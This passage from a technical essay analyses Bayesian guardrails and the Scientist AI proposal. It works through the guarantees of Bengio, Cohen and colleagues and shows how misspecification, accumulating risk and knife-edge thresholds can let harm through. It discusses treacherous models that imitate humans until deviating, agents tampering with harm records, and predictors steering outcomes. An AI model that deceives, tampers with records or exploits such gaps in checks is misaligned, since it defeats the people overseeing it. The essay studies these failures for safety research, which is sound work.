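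This works on a single network, but it recovers only the uncertainty in that network's forecasts. It can't show whether a second network, trained on the same data from a different random start, might be equally confident of something else. An argument that an ideal Bayesian would notice its own ignorance and act cautiously doesn't apply to a single network without evidence that the network's forecasts reflect its ignorance.

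### What post-training changes

The systems people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers reward some answers over others. A common version maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the base model. If the optimization were perfect, the new probability of an answer x would be:

new probability of x ∝ (base probability of x) · e^(reward of x / β)

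Suppose β is 0.1 and one kind of answer, to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, earns 1 point more than every other kind. The exponential multiplies its odds by about 22,000, so its probability rises to 96%. This new probability is no longer a forecast, because nobody expects 96% of the people who wrote similar text to have answered that way.

This also means that post-training can turn a small error in the base model, one that barely raises its loss, into a large difference in behaviour. If the base model had wrongly given that answer a probability of 1 in 10,000, its log loss in that context would be only 0.0014 nats higher, but the final probability would be 69% instead of 96%.

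Real post-training doesn't reach this optimum, but its effects are large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also greatly increased capabilities and barely changed the loss.

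Conversely, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, two broad capability indices showed no matching break in their trends. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, which a base model's loss on existing text doesn't measure. So loss is some evidence about the predictor inside a deployed system, but rather weak evidence about what the system can do.

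Post-training can also make the forecasts worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The average gap was under 1 percentage point for the base model and about 7 points after post-training. In their coin experiments, Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 followed the Bayesian pattern less closely than the largest GPT-3 model, and they suggest that the extra training to follow instructions may be the reason.

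## Guardrails that need the true theory among their hypotheses

Post-training turns a predictor into a system that acts, so some researchers would rather keep the predictor separate and use it to check an agent's proposed actions. A guardrail is a check that blocks an action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove that a Bayesian guardrail can come with a mathematical guarantee if the true theory of the data is among its hypotheses and has positive prior weight. Bengio later developed the idea into Scientist AI, a proposal for a predictor without goals.

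### Choosing a cautious theory

A theory here is a probability distribution over everything the guardrail observes, together with a harm probability for each action the agent might take. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' harm estimates works badly if the right member is in a small minority. Using the highest estimate is safe, but one member with an absurd theory can then block every action.

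Their compromise is to multiply each theory's posterior probability by its harm probability and pick the theory with the largest product. This is the cautious theory, and the guardrail blocks the action if the cautious theory's harm probability is above some threshold. Here is an example with three theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
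| B | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

B is the cautious theory, so the guardrail uses its harm probability of 30%. The posterior predictive, which sums each theory's posterior probability times its harm probability, is 5.1%. With a threshold of 10%, the guardrail blocks an action that it would allow if it used the posterior predictive instead.

If the data are independent draws from the true theory, the class is countable and the theories all make different predictions, the posterior probability of the truth goes to 1. At some point the truth therefore has a higher posterior than any other theory. Write w\* and h\* for the truth's posterior and harm probability, and w_c and h_c for the cautious theory's. From then on:

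w\*·h_c ≥ w_c·h_c ≥ w\*·h\*

The first inequality holds because the truth has the highest posterior, and the second holds because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by w\* gives h_c ≥ h\*, so from then on the guardrail never underestimates the risk.

The theorem doesn't specify when this starts. If C is the true theory in the table, the guardrail's 30% is far below the real risk of 90%, because C doesn't yet have the highest posterior. The guarantee also requires independent data, but an agent's actions change what it observes next, and Bengio and colleagues call the requirement unrealistic.

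### A bound for data of any kind

Without independence, the true theory may never get the highest posterior. For example, two theories might make different predictions about the first observation and the same predictions about everything after it, so the odds between them never change after that first step. But the true theory's posterior is still unlikely to fall very far, which is enough for a second guarantee.

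Let w be the truth's prior weight and w_t its posterior after t observations. Write μ(z) for the probability that the truth gives to the next observation z, given the past, and ξ(z) for the posterior predictive's probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the truth's weight by μ(z)/ξ(z), so it multiplies the inverse of that weight by ξ(z)/μ(z). Now average the new inverse over observations drawn from the truth:

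Σ μ(z) · (1/w_t) · ξ(z)/μ(z) = (1/w_t) · Σ ξ(z) ≤ 1/w_t

The sum runs over the observations that have positive probability under the truth, and their total probability under ξ is at most 1. So the inverse posterior of the truth doesn't rise in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale.

Bengio and colleagues explain the next step with a stock whose price is the inverse posterior. Suppose an investor buys at the initial price of 1/w and sells if the price ever reaches 1/δ times that. If the chance of this were greater than δ, the investor would make a profit on average, which is impossible with a price that doesn't rise in expectation. This is Ville's inequality, and it gives:

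with probability at least 1 − δ, w_t never falls below δ·w

If the truth has a prior weight of one in a million, there is a 99% chance that its posterior stays above one in 100 million forever. In the earlier example with an always-heads coin as the rival, a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row, which would reduce its posterior to 1/1,025. The inequality limits the probability of the posterior ever getting that low to about 1 in 512, roughly twice the actual probability. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the bound is almost exact.

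To get a harm bound from this, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. The combined posterior is never more than 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α stays in. If α is less than δ·w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in this set at every step, so the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one. The guardrail can use this maximum as its bound at every step and for every action.

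With a prior of one in a million and δ at 1%, α has to be below 10^(−8), so the set can contain about 100 million theories, any one of which can block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

If the truth is outside the class, w is 0. The inequality then guarantees only that the truth's posterior never falls below zero, and α would have to be negative, which is impossible for a cutoff. Like the ln(1/w) bound on prediction error, the theorem remains correct but doesn't limit anything.

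### When the closest theory replaces the true one

Bengio and colleagues remark that "in practice" their convergence result extends to classes that don't contain the true theory. We can replace the true theory with the set of theories in the class that have the minimum relative entropy (KL divergence) to it, and the posterior probability of that set goes to 1. This is Berk's result again, and it needs further conditions in infinite classes.

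The remark restores the convergence result but not the harm bound. If one theory is uniquely closest, the two-step inequality still works with that theory in place of the truth, and it proves that the cautious theory's harm probability is at least as high as the closest theory's. But the closest theory's harm probability may be far below the real one, and the proof doesn't connect the two.

Even the stand-in bound can fail if several theories tie, as they do for the earlier fair coin with models of 0.75 and 0.25. The paper's appendix also describes this kind of case. Suppose the 0.75 theory gives some action a 1% risk and the 0.25 theory gives it 40%. The guardrail relies on the 1% theory whenever that theory's odds exceed 40 to 1, which happens when heads lead tails by at least four. After 1,000 tosses, this is true in 46% of runs.

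The bound for dependent data doesn't carry over either, because the closest theory's inverse posterior can rise in expectation. Suppose the real heads probability is 0.55 and the two coins start with equal weights. The 0.75 coin is closest, and its inverse posterior starts at 2. After one toss it is 1.33 if the result is heads and 4 if it is tails, so its expected value is 2.53.

Bengio's blog post behind the paper, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), relies on a similar substitution. He argues that if the correct hypothesis predicts harm, then some plausible hypothesis does too, so an action is safe when no plausible hypothesis predicts harm. But he describes the correct hypothesis as the true one "or at least the best hypothesis that a human could conceive". The argument is valid for the true hypothesis, but an action can be harmful without the best available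 hypothesis predicting the harm.

Bengio says the really serious danger is missing hypotheses, meaning those that have high probability under the exact posterior but that the neural network approximating it almost never generates. Sampling from the network therefore won't reveal them. He suggests searching more widely and including every theory in the scientific literature, so that the network would leave out only hypotheses that people also miss. More computing power can help with this kind of omission, but it can't give posterior weight to a theory that isn't in the class.

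### How more data can make a guardrail less safe

Suppose an action has a true harm probability of 0.3, and the data don't record whether such actions caused harm. Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow this, for instance when the definition of harm comes from a language model instead of from observed accidents. The class contains two theories with equal priors:

- Theory 1 gives the action a harm probability of 0.01.
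- Theory 2 gives it 0.4, but predicts the data worse by 0.01 nats per observation.

At first, theory 2 has the larger product and the guardrail uses 0.4, which is above the true risk. The guardrail switches to theory 1 when the odds in favour of that theory exceed 0.4/0.01, or 40 to 1. The log odds grow by 0.01 per observation on average, and ln 40 is 3.69, so this takes about 370 observations. From then on the guardrail uses 0.01, which is a thirtieth of the true risk. With a threshold of 0.1, it then allows the action it blocked when it had less data.

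Noise can make the switch happen earlier or later, but if the data are independent, the switch eventually becomes permanent. A prior that favours theory 2 by a million to one only delays the switch to about 1,750 observations. The rule with the α cutoff has the same problem. With α at 10^(−8), theory 2 drops out of the set after about 1,840 observations, and making α ten times smaller keeps it in for only 230 more.

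Recording harm would help a great deal. Each recorded outcome of this action would favour theory 2 by about 0.76 nats on average, because 0.4 is a much better forecast than 0.01 when the true risk is 0.3. If more than roughly one observation in 76 came with such a record, the data as a whole would favour theory 2. But a guardrail is meant to prevent some harms from ever happening, and those harms will never be recorded.

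The example also suggests that a guardrail needs a weaker condition than realizability. It would be enough for some theory to assign the action at least its true risk and keep the posterior weight it needs to stay in the set. Such a theory could be wrong about many other things, but small errors unrelated to harm can lower its posterior weight enough to remove it from the set.

Bengio and colleagues discuss one case in which the right theory does keep its weight. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and a second predicts when harm is recorded as having occurred. If they agree about everything else, they predict the same data as long as the recording works properly, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. A small enough α will probably keep both in the set.

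An agent that tampers with the records breaks this arrangement. The data then follow the second theory, and the first loses weight, perhaps dramatically. Until then, the first theory is still in the set, and if tampering counts as harmful under it, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt. It is important that the guardrail works the first time, because successful tampering makes the correct theory of harm look like the worse predictor.

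### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine, or bandit, with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden list of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a one, and each payout is that average plus random noise. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a limit, set at roughly the best arm's expected average reward. The agent therefore seeks high rewards but must avoid very high ones. An episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

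The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. The first used the cautious theory, the second the set with the α cutoff, the third the posterior predictive, and the fourth the true harm probability, which a real guardrail would not know. Even the fourth allowed many explosions when the threshold was 0.1, because risks accumulate. Taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each would cause an explosion 93% of the time.

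With the α cutoff near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as the posterior predictive, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The cautious theory was about as restrictive as a very low α, although this experiment violates its assumption that the data are independent.

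There are 1,024 possible hidden lists with equal prior probability, so a guarantee that holds 95% of the time requires α to be below about 0.00005. In a separate test, guardrails with larger values of α overestimated the risk much more often across all actions than the theorem guarantees. That good overall result came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

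The true list is always among the 1,024, so the experiment shows how much is lost through caution when the class contains the truth. It doesn't test what happens when the truth is missing. That could be tested with a machine whose hidden list contains a 2 and a guardrail that still considers only zeros and ones.

### Asking for help when models disagree

The set with the α cutoff comes from an earlier paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, who used it for imitation. Their learner watches a human act, keeps a posterior over models of that human, and selects the plausible models by the same rule. It takes each action with the *lowest* probability that any of these models assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the human to act instead.

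Suppose one plausible model predicts that the human accepts an offer with probability 0.9 and declines with probability 0.1, while another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The learner accepts with probability 0.6, declines with probability 0.1 and asks the human with probability 0.3. If the true model of the human is among the plausible models, the learner is never more likely to take an action on its own than the human would be. If the learner asks with probability θ, each action's total probability, including the times when the human acts, is at most 1 + θ times its probability with the human in charge.

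These factors multiply over a long run, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rare. Their bound on events that would be unlikely with the human in charge holds however complicated the behavior of the human and the environment is, and unlike earlier theories of imitation, it doesn't require restarts. It assumes only that the true model of the human belongs to a known countable class. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, which the designers have to estimate because they don't know which model is true.

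The toy example is a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The class contains 531,441 possible models of the agent's choices, again including the true one. Over 20 runs with α at 10^(−14), the learner asked for help with an average of 487 out of roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit.

### The dispute about realizability

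Cohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presented this result as an answer to the worry about treacherous models, which are hidden planners that imitate people until a false prediction would do the most damage. If the true model is also in the plausible set, its prediction differs from the treacherous model's at that moment, and the learner asks for help. Cohen acknowledged that this assumes realizability, and defended the assumption by arguing that an imitator can be bigger than the human it models. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that no learner can contain a model of the whole world.

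The first commenter worried that the number of requests for help may grow in proportion to the prior weight of treacherous models divided by that of the correct one. If the correct model takes 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, this ratio is about 2^100, or 10^30. The commenter suspected that a better bound would also require giving up realizability. Cohen agreed that the proven bound was no better than this, but expected treacherous models to take more bits to describe than the correct one, since they have to compute both what the human would do and when to deviate from it.

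Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah pointed out that the Bayesian represents the training process, not the trained model. Hubinger still thought most of the danger came from the differences between real training and Bayesian updating.

Vanessa Kosoy disagreed, and proposed training a network on artificial environments drawn from a prior and rewarding it for declining to predict when it is unsure. If the real environment comes from the same prior, the network can't tell training from deployment, so it can't wait for deployment to misbehave. Hubinger answered that any competitive system would be able to tell them apart. Kosoy replied that he must then think realizability is false, in which case the main weakness of Cohen's result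 would be its realizability assumption rather than the gap between deep learning and Bayes. Hubinger accepted that realizability, as she defined it, was the difficulty, and doubted that the assumption would hold in practice.

Another commenter worried that the neural networks in an ensemble might share the same errors, so that none resembled the human closely enough to disagree. Cohen agreed and said the claim was only to have solved the problem in theory, for an idealized Bayesian.

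The argument continued a few months later in the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), by abramdemski, who also co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. He imagined a learner modeling Sally, who has strong opinions about flowers, butter and many other small things. No model predicts all her opinions correctly, but a harmless one is right about flowers and a treacherous one is right about butter. If butter then becomes a huge part of Sally's life, the harmless model can fall so far behind that every model left in the plausible set is treacherous. If the class contains the true model, there is a limit to how far bad luck can set that model back, but this limit doesn't apply to a model that is only roughly right.

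Cohen answered that real systems run for a finite time. Some model will be the best at the end, and a model whose weight becomes tiny rarely recovers, so there should be some α low enough to keep that best model in the set throughout.

The two biased coins show how low α might have to be. If the real coin is fair, then in about half of all runs of 1,000 tosses, the model that leads at the end was at some point behind by at least 59,049 to 1. For runs of a million tosses, the odds are more than 10^160 to 1. If one of the two models were true, the chance of it falling behind by 59,049 to 1 at any point would be at most 1 in about 29,500, however long the run. Cohen is right that some α works for any given length, but without realizability it may have to shrink very quickly as runs get longer. With a lower α, more models count as plausible and there are more requests for help.

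Cohen also argued that harmless and treacherous models should be equally affected, since for any fact about Sally there should be models of both kinds that include it. In Cohen's view, an intelligent system would also generate new hypotheses, including one that combined the flowers with the butter. Both points are plausible, and abramdemski called the first a new way of thinking about the problem. But they are guesses about which models a real system would contain, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

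abramdemski suggested that other theories of learning could do better, including one that uses sets of distributions as hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues list a similar idea among their open problems. They would like bounds that need only partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision, so that no single theory has to be right about everything. In the example with the 0.3 risk, such a bound would have to let a partial theory that is right about the danger keep its influence, even when a rival predicts the rest of the data slightly better.

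## The Scientist AI argument for a predictor without goals

The guardrail theorems describe a Bayesian who computes every posterior exactly. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and it might develop goals of its own and bias its harm estimates to serve them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding this with Scientist AI, a system that would be trained to explain and predict the world but never to act in it.

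In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues turn the proposal into a formal argument. They list their assumptions, so we can check which conclusions depend on the class containing a true model.

### Facts and claims

The predictor, Q, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which Q returns 0.05 for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system.

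Before training, software sorts every record into two kinds. Direct measurements, proved theorems, and the outputs of executed code count as facts. Everything else counts as a communication act, a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. That record is true even though the claim is false.

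A second component, the Explainer, generates unobserved statements that might explain a record, including why someone made a claim. Whenever someone claims X, these statements must include "X is true", and Q must assign that a probability. This trains Q to estimate whether claims are true even on subjects with no direct measurements, and a user can ask whether X is true instead of what a person would say about X.

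The training target is a Bayesian posterior, P_n, obtained by conditioning a prior, P_0, over causal models on a fixed dataset D_n of n records. The causal models are programs that specify how each variable depends on others. The training loss is zero only if the predictor Q matches P_n on every query. In principle, Q could still forecast the next token by giving the probability that a text's continuation begins with that token.

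### Training that never rewards effects

A predictor can make itself right by changing the world. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose, plays for Brazil and throws the game. Developers would encourage this if they rewarded predictions for coming true after release, or kept whichever version of the network had predicted best in use. Bengio and colleagues forbid both. They fix the dataset before training and don't allow the effects of Q's answers to influence the objective, the updates or the choice of version. Observations of those effects can be added only to a larger dataset for a later training run.

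Q can still predict the effects its answers would have. Sometimes several answers would each come true if published. A forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of failing might start a run that makes the forecast accurate, but a forecast of 5% might also have been accurate if it had been published instead. Separate code, called the scaffold, chooses between such forecasts by rules that people can inspect.

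The scaffold also runs a guardrail, which uses Q to estimate the probability of some harm H with and without releasing an answer. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of H by at least a threshold α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that saying so would cause harm, so the guardrail withholds the prediction.

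Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior itself has no stake in the future. Let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. For a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow, σ might swap heads and tails, along with everything that depends on the result. The dataset lies in the past, so σ doesn't change it, and:

P_n(σy | σx) = P_0(σy, σx, D_n) / P_0(σx, D_n) = P_0(y, x, D_n) / P_0(x, D_n) = P_n(y | x)

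This property is called consequence-invariance. The true distribution doesn't appear in the proof, so the result holds even if every model in the class is wrong.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the argument with a number z that moves one step left or right at a time, in a direction influenced by Q's published forecast. To steer z towards 10, a predictor would have to push right at both 5 and −5. In their setup, swapping left and right preserves the prior, so an invariant predictor that pushes right at 5 must push left at −5 and can't steer towards 10. It could still steer towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the prior has, which they don't analyse.

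A predictor with no stake in the outcome can still be badly wrong, like the learner that became certain a coin landed heads 75% of the time when the real rate was 55%. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that even in a system with no hidden goals, the equivalent of persistent goals can arise wherever its world model doesn't match reality. This is partly right, since a predictor that always overstates the risks of one drug will keep moving patients to a competing drug. But Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, describes dangerous agency as achieving goals robustly, despite randomness and opponents. A fixed error can do a lot of damage, but it doesn't adapt to keep moving patients if doctors stop following the predictions.

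### What the accuracy argument assumes

Under the paper's Requirement 3.11, at least one causal model must be correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on it gives exactly the true distribution, P\*. The prior must also give every model positive weight. Together these conditions amount to realizability. Bengio and colleagues defend the requirement by pointing out that their models can be programs of any length. By the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any effective procedure, the class then includes every known scientific model.

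This shows that the class is very large. But known scientific models are approximations, so a class could contain all of them without containing a true model. It is harder to say whether even a class of all programs can contain a true model of a world that includes the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues say that P_n settles down, with probability 1, as data accumulate. This claim depends on realizability. A standard theorem guarantees it if the data come from the prior's mixture of models. If a correct model has positive prior weight, the inequality behind the ln(1/w) bound extends the guarantee to the real data. Without a correct model, P_n can fail to settle down, as it does for the fair coin when the two models give heads a probability of 0.25 and 0.75.

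Requirement 3.16 is that the data are informative. As the dataset grows, the information it provides about the causal model must approach the most that all observable variables could provide. The formal condition averages over the *prior*, so it describes what the learner expects to learn and doesn't guarantee that it will learn the truth. With equal prior weights on the coins of 0.25 and 0.75, the expected information approaches its maximum of one bit however the real coin behaves. The requirement is therefore met even when the truth is 0.55 and the learner becomes certain of 0.75.

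*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different objection, that nobody can deduce the right causal model from passive data without causal assumptions or experiments. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they use causal language. The 2026 design requires models to respect time order, and its dataset would include the results of experiments that people have already run. So the objection is too strong as a general claim, but it is more serious for the guardrail, which must predict what happens when a new kind of system releases its answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data.

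Assumption 4.13 is that Q converges to P_n with more training on the same data. More precisely, the share of deployment queries on which Q's error exceeds a threshold goes to zero, and the threshold itself shrinks to zero. As usual, this allows large errors in rare contexts, so Q could still be wrong about every query on engineered viruses. The design reserves a minimum share of training queries for questions about harm, which should help.

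Bengio and colleagues also accept that Q will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution over so many statements. The design can therefore be misspecified in two ways, because the truth may lie outside the class of causal models and the network cannot represent the posterior exactly.

### The limit result

Let a_H(Q) be the amount by which deploying Q behind its guardrail raises the log odds of harm H over the whole deployment, compared with never answering. The designers choose the largest acceptable increase, A_safe. Appendix A of the paper states that, as training continues:

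a_H(Q) → a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe

The arrow comes from the accuracy argument. The inequality is an assumption, called guardrail adequacy, and checking each answer separately doesn't establish it. Suppose α is 0.01 and the scaffold releases 1,000 answers that each raise the log odds of harm by 0.009. If the effects add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 8,100, which takes the risk from one in a million to 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume adequacy for the particular harm and deployment, and justifying it is most of the difficulty.

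The guardrail's sharp cut-off creates a smaller problem for the arrow. Suppose α is 0.1 and P_n puts the increase in log odds from some answer at exactly 0.1. A guardrail that used P_n would withhold the answer, but one that used a network's estimate of 0.0999, or even 0.099999, would release it. Q can therefore get as close to P_n as we like while its guardrail still gives the opposite result. Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues exclude this "knife-edge case" from what Q can learn about P_n, but the limit result doesn't exclude it.

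Such ties would be rare if queries arrived at random, but an agent that tries to do as much as the guardrail permits will propose actions close to the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin as the remedy. If Q's estimate of the increase is always within m of P_n's, the scaffold can withhold every answer for which Q's estimate is α − m or more. It then withholds every answer it would withhold using P_n, plus some that it would release using P_n. It is hard to determine m because the convergence assumption limits errors in probabilities, while the guardrail compares log odds, which magnify errors in small probabilities. Suppose P_n gives a 0.01% chance of harm if the scaffold withholds an answer and a 1% chance if the scaffold releases it. Releasing the answer then raises the log odds of harm by 4.6. A network whose estimates are within one percentage point of both figures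 could estimate 0.01% in both cases, which gives no increase.

To keep log odds finite, the paper treats any probability below some small ε as equal to ε. If ε is one in a million, keeping the error in the increase in log odds to at most 0.1 requires probabilities accurate to about five in 100 million.

### The bound on dangerous predictors during training

Developers will stop training before the limit, and the network might become dangerous on the way there. Theorem 5.26 addresses this. Call a predictor dangerous if a_H(Q) exceeds A_safe, and sort all predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. The theorem uses two quantities:

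- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when developers set the network's parameters at random.
- C_bad limits how much training can concentrate on them. At every step and in every band, the dangerous share is at most C_bad times what it was before training.

The bound is:

probability of a dangerous predictor at any given step ≤ C_bad · R_shell

The proof is that the dangerous share in each band after training is at most C_bad · R_shell, so the average over bands can't be higher. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

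The theorem doesn't assume realizability, or even that Q is accurate. But its usefulness depends on two numbers, C_bad and R_shell, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge nobody can compute directly in practice. They expect C_bad to be small because training never rewards predictions for their effects, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. They expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors.

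Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical turns per user. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a band would make any particular error. If the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They call this an "unstructured independence heuristic" and say that the 1% is only illustrative. In his talk, Bengio made a similar calculation for Go, where a player with a 1% chance of making a good move each turn has a 10^(−200) chance of making 100 in a row.

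Independence is a poor assumption for a network that generalizes, because generalizing means giving similar answers to similar questions. A single flaw could produce all 10,000 errors. Suppose a network's harm estimate doesn't depend on the part of the query that specifies whether the scaffold releases the chatbot's reply. Its estimates with and without release are then always equal, so the estimated increase in harm is always zero and the guardrail lets every reply through. If one in a million networks in some band had this flaw, and the chatbot were harmful enough, R_shell would be at least one in a million.

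Such an obvious flaw would raise the loss on the training questions about harm, so it should be rare when the loss is low. Subtler shared flaws might raise the loss very little, and a network with too little capacity to represent P_n must have some flaws.

An appendix makes the argument using geometry instead of independent queries. Suppose a predictor's errors can point in a million directions, 10,000 of which matter for harm. If errors are spread evenly, those 10,000 directions receive about 1% of the squared error on average, and the probability that they receive 5% or more is below 10^(−8,900). Bengio and colleagues warn that this advantage can disappear if the harmful errors line up with directions in which networks vary a lot without changing their loss. Shared parameters make this alignment more plausible.

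One proposed test is to train many networks and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would count against the argument, but finding none would not prove that the product is small. There is still a reasonable qualitative argument that training would have no obvious tendency to favor predictors that deceive people, but it doesn't justify a probability like 10^(−20,000).

### When the posterior misses the hazard

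The limit result and the theorem both use P_n to measure danger. Suppose that releasing certain answers would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 30%, but that under P_n it rises only from 0.1% to 0.1001%. The true increase in log odds is about 6, while the increase under P_n is 0.001. With A_safe at 0.5, a network that copies P_n perfectly counts as safe, and the theorem does not cover the harm it causes.

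Training can even remove a correct warning, because a network that correctly predicted this hazard would differ from P_n, and the loss penalizes any such difference. More computing power would then make the guardrail less safe, as more data did in the earlier example with two theories of harm.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that whether P_n recognizes the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". They also say that using P_n both as the training target and to judge deployment turns generalizing to deployment into an optimization problem. It would be more accurate to say that this moves the generalization problem into P_n.

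In the Scientist AI argument, P_n represents the uncertainty that missing evidence leaves, which makes the guardrail more cautious. This works when some model in the class includes the hazard and the data haven't yet counted against that model. Under misspecification, though, more data can remove the uncertainty even though every model in the class is wrong.

In an interview recorded in April 2026 with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said the guarantee covers bad things the AI does of its own accord because of implicit or uncontrolled goals. This is a much narrower claim than his talk's description of "completely trustworthy" machines. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says it doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. The errors of a misspecified posterior are honest but not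 one-off, because every copy of the system makes the same error whenever the same kind of question comes up.

### Would facts still explain the claims?

P_n can recognize a hazard that people overlook only if it distinguishes what is true from what people say. Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the leading causal models will typically give facts a central role in explaining claims. The argument for this assumption is that one fact can explain what many sources say in many contexts, while a model without that fact has to account for each claim separately.

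Part of this should still hold under misspecification. Suppose ten sources each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and are independently right 90% of the time. A model that treats every answer as an unrelated coin toss has a log loss of 6.9 nats per question. A model with one hidden fact behind the ten answers has a log loss of about 3.9. Over 1,000 questions, the second model's total loss is about 3,000 nats lower, so even a badly misspecified posterior would probably favour models in which the sources share a common cause.

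However, the common cause might be the accepted view rather than the fact. A model that replaces "X is true" with "most experts believe X" can predict the same text equally well. Direct measurements could distinguish the two models, but there are far fewer of them. Suppose the class contains no model that gets both the text and the measurements right. If a model built around accepted views predicts each of a billion claims 0.001 nats better than one built around facts, it gains a million nats. It could do 5 nats worse on each of 10,000 measurements, losing 50,000 nats, and still have a much better total score. When the model is asked whether a new technology is safe, its answer might reflect what people think rather than whether the technology is safe.

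Misspecification can also make the posterior far too confident even when it concerns the right kind of variable. If every model in the class assumes that sources err independently, ten agreeing sources with 90% reliability multiply the odds by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. If nine of them copied the tenth, the evidence should multiply the odds by only 9.

Bengio and colleagues propose testing the assumption in any real system by inspecting the Explainer's suggestions and checking whether Q's answers about a claim are consistent with its answers about who made it. They propose testing a related assumption about meaning with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. When asked what might prove hard, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of unobserved variables drift during training. These tests would catch many kinds of drift, but they could miss a mistake that nearly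 everyone shares, because such a mistake can be perfectly consistent. A more direct test would be to leave out of the training data measurements that contradicted the accepted view at the time, then see whether Q predicts them.

### What margins and abstention can fix

Bengio and colleagues anticipate the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable and data are finite. They answer that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit. Short of that limit, they say, Q can average over several sets of the Explainer's suggestions to reduce its approximation error, developers can set conservative margins, and the system can abstain when it is very uncertain. They add that approximation errors don't by themselves create a reward for steering the world. This last point seems right and is the strongest part of their case.

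The other replies mostly address the gap between Q and P_n. A margin based on that gap doesn't help if P_n is wrong by more than the margin. Abstention depends on uncertainty, so the two-coin learner would soon have stopped abstaining. Abstaining is also safe only where doing nothing is safe, a condition Bengio and colleagues state.

Developers therefore need evidence that doesn't come from the posterior. According to Wiblin, critics doubt that the approach would be so technically solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable, but treats Scientist AI as one component alongside independent verification and operational controls. In one of its examples, an agent proposes to deploy a software patch. Q would forecast the consequences. Engineers could also run the patch on an isolated copy of the system, and this test might reveal a failure that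 no model in the class predicts.

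## Whether a class of all computer programs solves the problem

Bengio and colleagues defended their realizability requirement by pointing out that their models can be programs of any length. Ray Solomonoff had proposed a prior over all computer programs in 1964, and his predictor is still the usual example of a learner whose class leaves nothing out.

### Weighting programs by their length

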